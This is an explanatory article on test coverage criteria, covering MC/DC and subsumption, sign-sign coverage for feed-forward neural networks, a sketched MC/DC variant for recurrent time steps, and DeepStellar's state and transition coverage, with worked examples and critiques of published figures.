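Removing requirements can also change the ranking. In the decision "x > 0 or x > 5", the second condition can never change the outcome on its own, because whenever x is above 5 it is also above 0. Suppose a coverage tool implements MC/DC by requiring, for each condition, a pair of tests that shows its independent effect. The requirement for x > 5 is infeasible, so the tool removes it. The tests x = 1 and x = 0 then score 100%, although x > 5 is false in both. Condition coverage still requires a test such as x = 6, so this version of MC/DC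 no longer subsumes it. The aviation definition avoids the problem by requiring condition coverage separately.

Frankl and Weyuker found the same effect in criteria that follow data through a program. One of these, all-uses, requires that for each assignment to a variable and each place where the program might read the assigned value, some test goes from the assignment to the read without changing the variable in between. In its original form, all-uses subsumes branch coverage, because every branch depends on a variable and so is a place where the program reads one.

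The feasible version of all-uses does not subsume feasible branch coverage. In Frankl and Weyuker's counterexample, the only assignment to a variable y is in code that can never run. A later branch reads y, which has no defined value, so the branch may go either way. All the pairs that link the assignment to the branch are infeasible, so the criterion does not require them, and no other required pair forces the tests to take both directions. Frankl and Weyuker prove that feasible all-uses does subsume feasible branch coverage if, for every feasible branch that reads a variable, some feasible path assigns the variable first.

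More generally, a ranking still holds after infeasible requirements are removed if every feasible requirement of the weaker criterion follows from at least one feasible requirement of the stronger one. Frankl and Weyuker show that this is true for branches and statements, and the same argument applies to transitions and states. A test that reaches a state must enter it by some transition, so that transition is feasible and stays on the list. The start state can be reached without a transition, but any test that makes a transition begins there and so covers it.

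How often these problems arise depends on the criterion. Kim and colleagues cite a textbook view that infeasible requirements are rare, and that when the stronger criterion has one, the corresponding requirement of the weaker criterion is often infeasible too. But Frankl and Weyuker found with their data-flow testing tool that paths that could not run made full coverage impossible in many programs. Recurrent networks can also have many infeasible requirements, as the unrolled toy network did.

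### Why a stronger criterion may find fewer faults

The courier program showed that a suite for a stronger criterion can miss a fault that a suite for a weaker one exposes. That might be bad luck in the choice of parcels, so a fairer comparison uses the probability that a randomly chosen suite exposes a fault. *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1993) showed that subsumption does not guarantee a higher probability for the stronger criterion either.

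A small example shows why. Suppose that the courier accepts whole-kilogram weights up to 40, and that a new fault gives the wrong price for every parcel above 30 kilograms. Three possible criteria are:

| Criterion | Required tests | Chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | One parcel from 21 to 40 kg | 50% |
| Boundary | One parcel of exactly 21 kg | 0% |
| Split | One parcel from 21 to 30 kg and one from 31 to 40 kg | 100% |

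The boundary criterion subsumes the heavy criterion, because a 21-kilogram parcel also falls between 21 and 40 kilograms. Yet the boundary criterion never exposes this fault, while a random heavy parcel does so half the time. The boundary criterion would do better if the programmer had written `weight > 21` instead of `weight > 20`, because only a 21-kilogram parcel would get the wrong price. It would always expose that mistake, while the heavy criterion would do so one time in 20.

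Frankl and Weyuker therefore introduced relations that are stricter than subsumption and more closely tied to exposing faults. Each criterion requires a test from each of certain groups of inputs. One criterion "properly covers" another if each of the weaker criterion's groups can be formed by combining groups from the stronger one, with each of the stronger criterion's groups counted only once. The split criterion properly covers the heavy criterion, since 21 to 30 and 31 to 40 together make up 21 to 40. The boundary criterion does not, because it leaves out 22 to 40. If a tester draws one input at random from each group, a criterion that properly covers another is at least as likely to expose a fault.

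If the set of possible sequences is finite, achieving transition coverage by drawing a sequence at random for each feasible transition is at least as likely to expose a fault as achieving state coverage by drawing one at random for each state, not counting the start state, which every test visits. This is because a sequence visits any other state exactly when it takes a transition into that state, and each transition enters only one state. The guarantee does not cover testers who pick the shortest sequence for each transition, or who use a search tool that favours certain sequences.

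Subsumption helps when a tester adds random tests one at a time and uses the criterion only to decide when to stop. With the same stream of tests, the tester cannot satisfy the stronger criterion before the weaker one. The suite for the stronger criterion therefore contains every test in the other suite and exposes at least the same faults, and any advantage comes only from additional tests.

### How many criteria can be ranked at all?

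One could instead define strength by the faults a suite exposes. In *Comparing test sets and criteria in the presence of hypotheses*, Hierons considers a relation under which one suite is at least as good as another if it exposes every faulty program that the other exposes. Without assumptions about which faults are possible, the first suite must contain all the other's tests, because for any test it lacks, some faulty program fails on that input alone. So all feasible criteria for which adding tests never does harm are incomparable under this relation. Hierons notes that subsumption ranks many more criteria, but that its ranking need not reflect their ability to detect faults.

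Kim and colleagues expect that most neural-network criteria will be incomparable even under subsumption. They do not prove this, but argue that theoretical comparison will usually be impossible and that experiments will often find counterexamples in both directions, as happens with branch and condition coverage in ordinary programs. Researchers have published several rankings of neural-network criteria, so the expectation needs checking pair by pair.

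Two criteria are most plausibly incomparable when they measure different quantities or use separate thresholds, because meeting a requirement of one then need not meet any requirement of the other. Criteria that divide the same quantity more or less finely are easier to rank. For example, ten-section neuron coverage subsumes five-section coverage, because each of the five wider sections consists of two of the ten narrower ones. Rate dominance also holds, because a suite that reaches $m$ of the ten narrow sections must reach at least $m/2$ of the five wide ones.

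If a test suite satisfies one criterion but not another, the first does not subsume the second, but no number of suites without such a counterexample can prove that it does. Kim and colleagues conclude that the only workable way to compare criteria for neural networks is to test them on many kinds of faults, ideally ones that developers have met in practice. No comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet, so they suggest using tools that insert artificial ones.

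## How can MC/DC be applied to neurons, and to successive time steps?

Testers can apply MC/DC to a neural network by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Sun and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and defined four criteria, of which sign-sign coverage is closest to MC/DC. It requires two tests between which one neuron changes sign, the others in its layer keep their signs, and a neuron in the next layer also changes sign. The other neurons' values may have changed in magnitude, so such a pair does not prove that the first neuron caused the change. Researchers have suggested applying the same idea between successive time steps of a recurrent network, but a published definition is hard to find.

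### Sign changes and value changes

Sun and colleagues assume that deeper neurons represent more complex features of the input. They conclude that tests should cover the effect of simpler features on more complex ones, as well as the presence of each feature.

A Boolean condition can change in only one way, from true to false or back. A neuron's value can change by any amount, so the researchers distinguish two kinds of change between a pair of tests. For a neuron with the weighted sum $u$ before ReLU and the output $v$ after it, they define

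$$\mathrm{sign} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } u = v \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sign is therefore positive when the sum is zero or more, and negative when ReLU replaces the sum with zero. A neuron has a sign change when its sign differs between the two tests. It has a value change when its values of $u$ in the two tests meet a criterion that the tester chooses, for example that they differ by at least a fixed amount, or that one is more than twice the other.

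Combining the two kinds of change gives four criteria. The definitions below follow *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the work.

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | Changes sign | Keep their signs | Changes sign |
| Value-sign (VS) | Changes value, keeps its sign | Keep their signs | Changes sign |
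| Sign-value (SV) | Changes sign | Keep their signs | Changes value, keeps its sign |
| Value-value (VV) | Changes value, keeps its sign | Keep their signs | Changes value, keeps its sign |

Sign-sign coverage replaces "true or false" with "positive or negative". The researchers added value-sign coverage because a decision neuron can change sign even when no neuron in the layer before it does. They added sign-value and value-value coverage because a network's answer depends on which output is largest, and that can change without any output crossing zero. They call their choice of these four variants empirical and accept that there are other ways to identify causal changes in a network.

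### The published example

Sun and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a small network that has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. All biases are zero. If A1 to A3 are the neurons of the first hidden layer and B1 to B3 those of the second, the weights give these sums:

$$A_1 = 4x + y, \qquad A_2 = -2y, \qquad A_3 = -x + y$$

$$B_1 = 2A_1 - 7A_2 + A_3, \qquad B_2 = 3A_1 + 6A_2 - 5A_3, \qquad B_3 = -A_1 + 4A_2 + 9A_3$$

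ReLU replaces any negative A with zero before the second layer uses it. The table shows the sums before ReLU for the example's six inputs.

| Input (x, y) | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
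| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9 | −1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Between the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), A1 goes from positive to negative. A2 goes from 0 to 2, which is not a sign change because zero counts as positive, and A3 stays negative. B1 goes from 0.8 to −14 and B3 goes from −0.4 to 8, so the two inputs meet the sign-sign requirement for the pairs (A1, B1) and (A1, B3).

The inputs (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1) illustrate sign-value coverage. A1 is again the only neuron in its layer to change sign, and B2 falls from 12 to 2.1, a factor of about 5.7. The inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) illustrate value-sign coverage, because no neuron in the first hidden layer changes sign but B3 goes from 8 to −0.5. The inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5) illustrate value-value coverage. They also leave every sign in the first hidden layer unchanged, and B3 falls from 8 to 2.7 without changing sign.

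### Counting requirements

Each criterion has one requirement for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. If layer $k$ has $s_k$ neurons, the total is

$$\sum_k s_{k-1} \cdot s_k .$$

The two hidden layers of the example give 3 × 3 = 9 requirements. One network in the researchers' experiments has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons. Neuron coverage has 152 requirements for these layers, while sign-sign coverage has 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860. Treating the 784 input pixels as conditions of the first hidden layer would add 52,528 more, so the researchers left pairs involving the input layer out of their main results.

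To shorten the list, they also tried keeping only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision neuron, reasoning that these were likely to influence it most. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed about the same.

One pair of tests can meet several sign-sign requirements, as the example shows, but within a layer those requirements all share one condition neuron, because the two tests differ in exactly one sign there. Similarly, the two tests in a unique-cause MC/DC pair differ in exactly one condition. The argument that gives MC/DC its minimum of n + 1 tests therefore applies here too, so the layer of 67 neurons needs at least 68 tests.

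### Finding the tests

Two randomly chosen inputs will rarely produce different signs in just one neuron of a 67-neuron layer, so the researchers construct the second test from the first. They mainly use linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities.

A ReLU network becomes linear once each neuron's sign is fixed, because the sign determines whether the neuron outputs its sum or zero. The method runs the network on a correctly classified input and records all the signs. It then reverses the signs required of the condition and decision neurons, keeps the other signs up to the condition's layer, and uses a solver to find the nearest input that meets these requirements. Distance is the largest change to any single input value.

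In the example, suppose that the first test is (0.1, 0) and the requirement concerns A1 and B1. The new input must satisfy four inequalities:

- $4x + y < 0$, so that A1 becomes negative
- $-2y \geq 0$, so that A2 keeps its sign
- $-x + y < 0$, so that A3 keeps its sign
- $14y < 0$, so that B1 becomes negative, because only A2 still contributes to it

The nearest solutions lie just beyond the point (0.02, −0.08). One of them, (0.019, −0.081), changes neither value by more than 0.081, whereas the hand-picked input (0, −1) changes one value by 1.

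If the inequalities have no solution, the method tries another starting input, up to 40 in the experiments. Even if all of them fail, the requirement may still be feasible. The method also keeps every sign in the earlier layers unchanged. The criterion does not require this, but trying other combinations would take too long.

In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) combined the solver with ordinary runs of the network. Their tool starts from a single input. Before each call to the solver, it searches the existing tests for one where a condition neuron's sum is close to zero, since a small change to that input is likely to reverse the sum's sign.

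Linear programming does not work for tanh and sigmoid, the usual activation functions in recurrent networks, and it is too slow for networks with millions of neurons. For these cases the journal version offers a gradient search. It moves the second input along the direction in which the network's output changes fastest. If too many other neurons change sign, the search moves the input back towards the first test, and otherwise further away. It adjusts the step size and stops after a set number of steps. Unlike linear programming, it may miss a solution even when the signs in the earlier layers stay fixed.

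### What the early experiments found

In 2018 Sun and colleagues trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each had three to five hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons and was at least 97% accurate. The generated tests reached 86.9% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial. Each solver call took less than a second on the three networks the researchers timed.

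On the network with layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, 21.1% of the value-value pairs were adversarial, compared with 18.9% of the sign-sign pairs, 15.8% of the value-sign pairs and 6.7% of the sign-value pairs. Pairs in deeper layers were harder to cover, and most adversarial examples came from tests aimed at the middle layers.

The researchers compared this with random testing. For each of the ten networks, they generated 100,000 variants of one image, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, and found an adversarial example for only one network. But random noise is a weak baseline. The solver looks for the smallest change that reverses two chosen neurons, which would tend to bring inputs close to the boundary between two labels regardless of how good the coverage criterion is.

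On larger image classifiers, the researchers replaced single neurons with features, which are groups of neurons that must all change sign together. Tests for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, covered more than 90% of the sign-sign requirements, and on average 84.36% of the tests were adversarial. For VGG16, a much larger network, they sampled 2,000 pairs of features. These features were arbitrary groups of up to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the neurons in a layer, and 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6% of the tests, respectively, were adversarial. Results in such experiments depend on how the tester groups the neurons. Usman and colleagues grouped them by feature map, the set of neurons that apply the same filter to different parts of an image.

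Ordinary test data give much lower coverage than tests built to increase coverage. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured all four criteria on three versions of LeNet, using up to 6,400 standard test images.

| Network | SS, 100 images | SS, 6,400 images | SV, 6,400 images | VS, 6,400 images | VV, 6,400 images |
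|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | 1.9% | 5.8% | 63.5% | 23.1% | 100% |
| 6 layers | 14.4% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7 layers | 1.9% | 11.9% | 8.6% | 15.3% | 15.7% |

Sign-sign coverage this low is weak evidence about whether the images are a good test set, because it results mainly from how seldom two separate photographs of digits differ in only one sign. The five-layer network had already reached 100% value-value coverage with 100 images, so value-value coverage could not distinguish a small test set from a large one on that network.

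Li and colleagues report that value-sign coverage on the seven-layer network fell from 15.7% with 3,200 images to 15.3% with 6,400. Adding images to a set cannot lower its coverage, so either they drew separate samples or the figures contain an error.

### Does the condition cause the change?

Sign-sign coverage seems to isolate a condition's effect as strictly as unique-cause MC/DC does. In *Concolic Testing*, Sun and colleagues write that the other neurons keep their signs "to ensure that the change is independent".

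This does not follow. A Boolean condition that stays true has not changed at all, but a neuron that stays positive may have gone from 0.1 to 100. Consider a decision neuron with the sum

$$u = 2a + 0.01b - 0.5,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two neurons after ReLU. In the first test $(a, b) = (0.5, 0.1)$, so $u = 0.501$. In the second $(a, b) = (0.1, 0)$, so $u = -0.3$. Suppose that $b$ is zero in the second test because its own sum is negative. Then $b$ has changed sign, $a$ has not, and $u$ has. The pair meets the requirement for $b$.

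Yet $b$ had almost no effect on $u$. Changing $b$ alone would have moved $u$ from 0.501 to 0.5, while changing $a$ alone would have moved it to −0.299. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) calls a condition masked if changing it while the other inputs stay fixed does not change the decision. By that definition, $b$ is masked in both tests.

The published example has the same defect. Each sum is linear, so the change in a decision neuron splits exactly into one part per condition, equal to that condition's weight times the change in its output. The next table lists these parts for the four pairs of inputs, with A1 as the condition each time. For the value-sign and value-value pairs, we assume the change in A1 is large enough to satisfy the tester's rule.

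| Criterion and decision | Change in the decision's sum | Part due to A1 | Part due to another neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign, B1 | 0.8 to −14 | −0.8 | −14 (A2) |
| Sign-value, B2 | 12 to 2.1 | +0.9 | −10.8 (A2) |
| Value-sign, B3 | 8 to −0.5 | +0.5 | −9 (A3) |
| Value-value, B3 | 8 to 2.7 | +0.1 | −5.4 (A3) |

In the sign-sign pair, A1 alone would lower B1 only to zero, which still counts as positive, while A2 alone would lower it to −13.2. In the other three pairs, A1 pushes the decision neuron in the opposite direction to its actual change.

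Value-sign coverage can even count a neuron that contributes nothing. In the pair of inputs for this criterion, A2's sum changes tenfold, from −2 to −0.2, which would satisfy a rule based on ratios. But ReLU turns both values into zero, so B3 receives nothing from A2 for either input.

Sun and colleagues picked these inputs for easy arithmetic and say that their algorithms find better pairs. Smaller changes reduce the problem but do not remove it. With the nearby input (0.019, −0.081), B1 falls from 0.8 to about −1.13, and A1 alone would still only bring it to zero.

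A tester could set a stricter requirement, that nothing reaching the decision neuron changes except the condition, and this can be feasible. The inputs (0.1, −0.02) and (0, −0.02) both give A2 a value of exactly 0.04 and A3 an output of zero. A1 goes from 0.38 to −0.02 and B1 from 0.48 to −0.28, so the change in A1 must be the cause. A looser rule, closer to masking MC/DC, would let the other neurons vary but count a pair only if the condition's contribution to the change would reverse the decision by itself and the other contributions together would not.

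Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, raise another objection to the MC/DC variants, which is that a neuron's effect may depend on which other neurons in its layer are active, and one pair of tests shows the effect for only one combination of them. They propose taking two neurons from one layer and one from the next, and testing all four combinations of active and inactive for each pair among the three. On three LeNet networks, 550 generated tests reached an average of 98.5% neuron coverage but only 31% coverage of these combinations.

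Sekhon and Fleming say that their criterion also covers the independent effect of a condition, but it records only which activations occur together. If a decision neuron is active exactly when one condition neuron is, the condition has the strongest possible effect. Two of the four combinations of their activations then never occur, so they can never be covered.

### A definition for successive time steps

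The journal version of the four criteria covers feed-forward networks. It defines a test suite for what it calls a stateless network, and each test in the suite is a single input. Sekhon and Fleming say the criteria do not generalise to recurrent networks.

Huang and colleagues disagree, writing in the paper that introduced the testing tool testRNN that the MC/DC criteria can be adapted to work between time steps, where they would encourage testing of the relations between those steps. They do not say what the conditions and decisions would be, or what must stay fixed. A later guide to the same tool, *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), lists temporal, neuron, boundary and step-wise coverage for recurrent networks but no form of MC/DC. In 2025, Li and colleagues applied the four criteria only to non-recurrent image classifiers.

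It is possible to construct a definition from the original idea. The one below is an illustration, not a published criterion. Its conditions are the elements of the hidden state at step $t-1$, and its decisions are the elements at step $t$. Two runs of the network meet the requirement for condition $i$ and decision $j$ if, at some step $t$:

1. element $i$ of the hidden state has opposite signs in the two runs at step $t-1$;
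2. every other element has the same value in both runs at step $t-1$;
3. the input at step $t$ is the same in both runs;
4. element $j$ has opposite signs in the two runs at step $t$.

The second point requires equal values, not just equal signs, to avoid the defect described above. The third is needed because a recurrent unit also receives the current input, which could otherwise cause the change.

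The meaning of "sign" must change as well. Under the ReLU definition, the sign is positive when the output equals the sum. For tanh this is true only at zero, so nearly every value would count as negative. The ordinary sign of the output works instead, but it is less meaningful than it is for ReLU, where a change of sign switches a neuron on or off. With tanh, going from 0.9 to 0.1 does not change the sign, although it affects the next step far more than going from 0.01 to −0.01, which does.

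A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how the definition works. Its hidden state starts at zero and follows

$$h_{t,1} = \tanh(2h_{t-1,1} + h_{t-1,2} + x_{t,1})$$
$$h_{t,2} = \tanh(h_{t-1,2} + x_{t,2})$$

After the first input, the hidden state is $h_1 = \tanh(x_1)$, with elements $a$ and $b$. If the second input is zero in every test, the sums at step 2 are $u = 2a + b$ for the first unit and $b$ for the second. Since tanh preserves signs, each element of the new hidden state has the same sign as its sum.

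| Test | First input (rounded) | a, b | Unit 1 at step 2: 2a + b | Unit 2 at step 2: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549, 0.203 | 0.5, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.549, 0.203 | −0.5, 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.100, 0.549 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.100, −0.549 | 0.1, −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in $a$, and unit 1 changes sign, so they meet the requirement for $a$ and unit 1. Tests 3 and 4 differ only in $b$ and meet the requirements for $b$ with both units. Three tests, the n + 1 minimum for two conditions, would be enough. A single test with $(a, b) = (-0.4, 0.5)$ could replace tests 1 and 2, since it gives $u = -0.3$ and pairs with test 3.

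### Zero weights and small weights

The fourth requirement in this example, for $a$ and unit 2, is infeasible. The weight from $a$ to unit 2 is zero, so if $b$ and the second input stay the same, unit 2 cannot change. No test suite can exceed 75% coverage unless the tester removes this requirement.

Under a definition that fixed only the signs, the same requirement would be feasible but meaningless. If the second element of the second input is −0.5 in both runs and $(a, b)$ goes from (0.5, 0.8) to (−0.5, 0.2), the sum for unit 2 goes from 0.3 to −0.3. The only sign change at step 1 is in $a$, so $a$ would count as having affected a unit to which it has no connection. A tester could reach 100% coverage without noticing that the connection is missing.

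Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, but small ones cause nearly the same difficulty. A unit's sum can be written as $wa + r$, where $w$ is the weight of the condition $a$ and $r$ is everything else. Because tanh keeps $a$ between −1 and 1, reversing the sign of $a$ can reverse the sign of the sum only if $r$ lies between $-|w|$ and $|w|$. With a weight of 0.01, $r$ must be within 0.01 of zero. The network may have no reachable state where this happens, and proving that it has none is much harder than finding a zero weight.

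It is also hard to hold the other units exactly fixed. Huang and colleagues' digit classifier reads an image one row of 28 pixels at a time, and its first recurrent layer has 128 hidden units. To change one unit and leave the other 127 unchanged, a tester must satisfy 127 equations by adjusting earlier pixels. Four rows provide only 112 pixels and five provide 140, so there are generally too few pixels to adjust before the end of the fifth row. Text makes the problem worse, because a tester can only replace one word with another, not adjust its value slightly.

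In practice, the second point of the definition would need a tolerance and a check that the remaining differences did not cause the change. For a plain recurrent network, the tester can do this check with the same split into parts as before. For an LSTM, the effects do not simply add up, because its gates multiply values. The tester can instead take the state from one run, replace the condition with its value from the other run, and recompute a single step.

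The unit's cell value must be replaced along with its hidden value. In an LSTM the two always have the same sign, so reversing the sign of only one would produce a state that the network can never reach. In Chilenski's terms they are strongly coupled, and it makes sense to treat them as one condition. Even with both replaced, a state assembled from two runs may be one that no input sequence produces, so this check is weaker evidence than a real pair of runs.

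### Does each time step need its own requirements?

The definition above accepts a pair of runs at any step, so a layer with $n$ hidden units has $n^2$ requirements, or 16,384 for the digit classifier's 128 units. A criterion could instead require each effect separately at every step. The first step would add no requirements, because the state before it is always zero, but the other 27 steps, one for each remaining row of the image, would bring the total to 442,368.

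Separate requirements for each time step would have the same problems as unrolling. The number of requirements would grow with the length of the sequence, and some requirements at early steps would be infeasible.

It makes sense to count each effect once, rather than separately for each step, because a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. A zero weight that rules out an effect at step 2 also rules it out at step 20. The two halves of a pair can also come from different steps. A single long sequence provides both halves if it reaches two suitable states and receives the same input after each.

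But the same weights can have different effects at different time steps, because whether a condition matters depends on $r$, which includes the current input. For example, one unit may affect another when the network reads the middle of a digit, but never when it reads the blank rows at the top. Separate requirements for groups of rows would reveal that difference. They are reasonable for images, where a row's position has a fixed meaning, but counting each effect once is better for text, where position has no such meaning.

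Either way, the requirements concern only the effect of one step on the next. Suppose a network must remember an opening bracket until the closing one arrives 20 steps later. A pair of runs could meet the requirement by showing that the unit storing the bracket affects its own value at the following step, even if the network always loses the information after five steps. To test for this loss, a criterion would have to follow the state over more steps.

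## How are state and transition coverage computed for a recurrent network?

Testers run the network on its training data, record the hidden state vector at each time step, and treat nearby vectors as one abstract state. State coverage is the share of these abstract states that a test suite visits. Transition coverage is the share of the recorded transitions between them that the suite repeats. DeepStellar, which Du and colleagues published in 2019, works this way. Its coverage rates depend heavily on how finely testers divide the vectors. The same 100 speech recordings cover 67.9% of the abstract states at one setting and 1.7% at another.

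### Grids before DeepStellar

Researchers divided hidden states into grids long before they measured coverage. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) used a grid to turn trained networks that accepted or rejected strings of 0s and 1s into readable finite-state machines. They divided the output range of each of the $N$ hidden neurons, from 0 to 1, into $q$ equal intervals, giving a grid of $q^N$ boxes.

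In the worked example, two neurons and $q = 3$ give nine boxes. The algorithm starts from the network's initial state, feeds in a 0 and a 1 separately, and records which box each leads to. It repeats this from every newly reached box until it finds no new ones. The search reaches six of the nine boxes, and the resulting machine accepts exactly the strings without three consecutive 0s.

Trying every input from every box works for two symbols and a few neurons, but a speech recogniser receives continuous sound and may have thousands of hidden units. Du and colleagues therefore used recorded runs instead of this search in DeepCruiser, their 2018 forerunner of DeepStellar, and reduced the number of dimensions before drawing the grid. Recording runs on a random 20% of the training data for DeepSpeech 0.3.0, Mozilla's speech recogniser, still produced about 90 billion numbers.

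### DeepStellar's abstraction, step by step

DeepStellar builds its model in five steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training data and record the state vector at every time step. The sequence of vectors from one input is a trace.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Keep each vector's position along the first $k$ directions and discard the rest.
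3. Along each direction $d$, find the lowest and highest recorded values, $lb_d$ and $ub_d$, and cut the range between them into $m$ equal intervals. This makes a grid of $m^k$ boxes.
4. Treat all vectors in the same box as one abstract state. Only boxes that the training data visited count as states of the model.
5. Record an abstract transition from one state to another if any trace moved between them in a single step. A step that stays in the same box counts as a transition from that state to itself.

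For example, if the values along the first direction run from −2 to 3 and $m = 5$, each interval is 1 wide, so 0.4 and 0.9 fall in the same interval.

The researchers then count how often each transition occurred. The probability of moving from abstract state $\hat{s}$ to $\hat{s}'$ is

$$\Pr(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') = \frac{\text{number of recorded steps from } \hat{s} \text{ to } \hat{s}'}{\text{number of recorded steps out of } \hat{s}}.$$

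The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

DeepCruiser uses a more detailed model, a Markov decision process, with separate probabilities for each group of similar inputs. It also has two criteria that DeepStellar lacks. Input space coverage counts the combinations of abstract state and input group that the tests exercise. Weighted input coverage also accounts for how likely the resulting transitions were in training. Du, Xie and colleagues briefly describe the DeepStellar tool in *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, where they say they plan to attach inputs to its transitions again.

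DeepStellar's abstraction seems to leave out half of an LSTM's memory. Its MNIST digit classifier has 81,674 parameters, which matches a layer of 128 LSTM units followed by ten outputs. Such a layer passes 128 hidden-state values and 128 cell-state values from one time step to the next, but the recorded vector has only 128 elements. Two time steps with the same recorded vector can therefore differ in their unrecorded values, and the network can respond differently to the same next input.

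### The criteria on a model with four states

Du and colleagues illustrate DeepStellar with three traces through four abstract states. The following traces are one way to obtain the transitions and probabilities in their diagram:

- $s_0, s_1, s_1, s_2$
- $s_0, s_1, s_3, s_3$
- $s_0, s_1, s_0, s_1$

| Transition | Recorded steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0 \to s_1$ | 4 of the 4 steps out of $s_0$ | 1 |
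| $s_1 \to s_0$ | 1 of the 4 steps out of $s_1$ | 0.25 |
| $s_1 \to s_1$ | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| $s_1 \to s_2$ | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| $s_1 \to s_3$ | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| $s_3 \to s_3$ | the only step out of $s_3$ | 1 |

Now suppose that a test suite consists of one test, which visits $s_0, s_1, s_1$. DeepStellar's five criteria score it as follows.

| Criterion | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic state coverage | Share of the model's states that the tests visit | 2/4 = 50% |
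| Weighted state coverage | The same, with each state weighted by its share of the distinct recorded vectors | 7/10 = 70% |
| n-step state boundary coverage | Share of the boxes outside the model, but at most n steps from it, that the tests visit | 0% |
| Basic transition coverage | Share of the model's transitions that the tests take | 2/6 = 33% |
| Weighted transition coverage | The same, with each transition weighted by its probability | 1.25/3 = 42% |

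The weighted state score comes from counting vectors. All three traces begin with the same all-zero vector, so they contain ten distinct vectors: two in $s_0$, five in $s_1$, one in $s_2$ and two in $s_3$. The states that the test visits together contain seven of the ten.

For weighted transition coverage, the test takes $s_0 \to s_1$, with weight 1, and $s_1 \to s_1$, with weight 0.25. The total weight is 3 because the probabilities out of each state add up to 1 and no trace leaves $s_2$. Each weight measures how often a transition is taken from its starting state, not how common it is overall. For example, $s_3 \to s_3$ and $s_1 \to s_2$ each occurred once in training, but $s_3 \to s_3$ has four times the weight because it is the only transition recorded from $s_3$.

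Basic transition coverage subsumes basic state coverage here, as it does for the turnstile.

Testers can replace the default weights. Du and colleagues tried inverted weights, meant to favour rare states, but the state coverage figures they report look wrong. On the MNIST network, one suite visits 618 of 632 states but scores only 9.97%. If "inverted" means one minus the original weight, those 618 states have a combined weight of about 617. Dividing that by the model's 6,186 transitions gives 9.97%, but the divisor should be the total weight of the model's states, 631, which gives 97.8%. This is almost the same as basic state coverage because, with hundreds of states, nearly every inverted weight is close to 1.

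### Boxes beyond the training data

Boundary coverage concerns boxes that no training run entered. The distance between two boxes is the number of intervals separating them along each direction, summed over all $k$ directions. The requirements for $n$-step boundary coverage are all boxes outside the model that are within distance $n$ of a training state.

The number of such boxes grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, an isolated state has 376 boxes within three steps of it and 8,988 within six steps.

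Some of these requirements may be infeasible. For example, a network with one tanh unit might have recorded values from −0.95 to 0.95, divided into ten intervals of width 0.19 that the training data all visited. Two-step boundary coverage adds two intervals at each end. The outermost ones begin at 1.14 and −1.14, but tanh stays between −1 and 1, so a test suite could reach at most two of the four added intervals, for a score of 50%.

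### How k and m change the result

$k$ and $m$ determine how many requirements the basic criteria have. The next table gives the counts for the MNIST LSTM and for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, an earlier version of Mozilla's recogniser.

| (k, m) | Boxes in the grid | MNIST LSTM: states | Transitions | DeepSpeech 0.1.1: states | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 25 | 28 | 162 | 26 | 187 |
| (3, 10) | 1,000 | 632 | 6,186 | 595 | 13,643 |
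| (3, 20) | 8,000 | 3,806 | 39,148 | 3,811 | 179,925 |
| (6, 10) | 1 million | 24,276 | 96,749 | 65,550 | 2,567,944 |
| (6, 20) | 64 million | 110,325 | 185,223 | 1,373,236 | 23,057,145 |
| (6, 40) | 4.1 billion | 194,765 | 213,978 | 15,804,002 | 38,324,511 |

At (2, 5), both networks have more states than the grid has boxes, so the program must have created some states outside the published bounds.

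The number of requirements sets a minimum size for a test suite. If the MNIST network reads an image one row at a time, each image takes 28 steps, so it can exercise at most 28 transitions. Full transition coverage then needs at least 221 images at (3, 10) and 7,643 at (6, 40).

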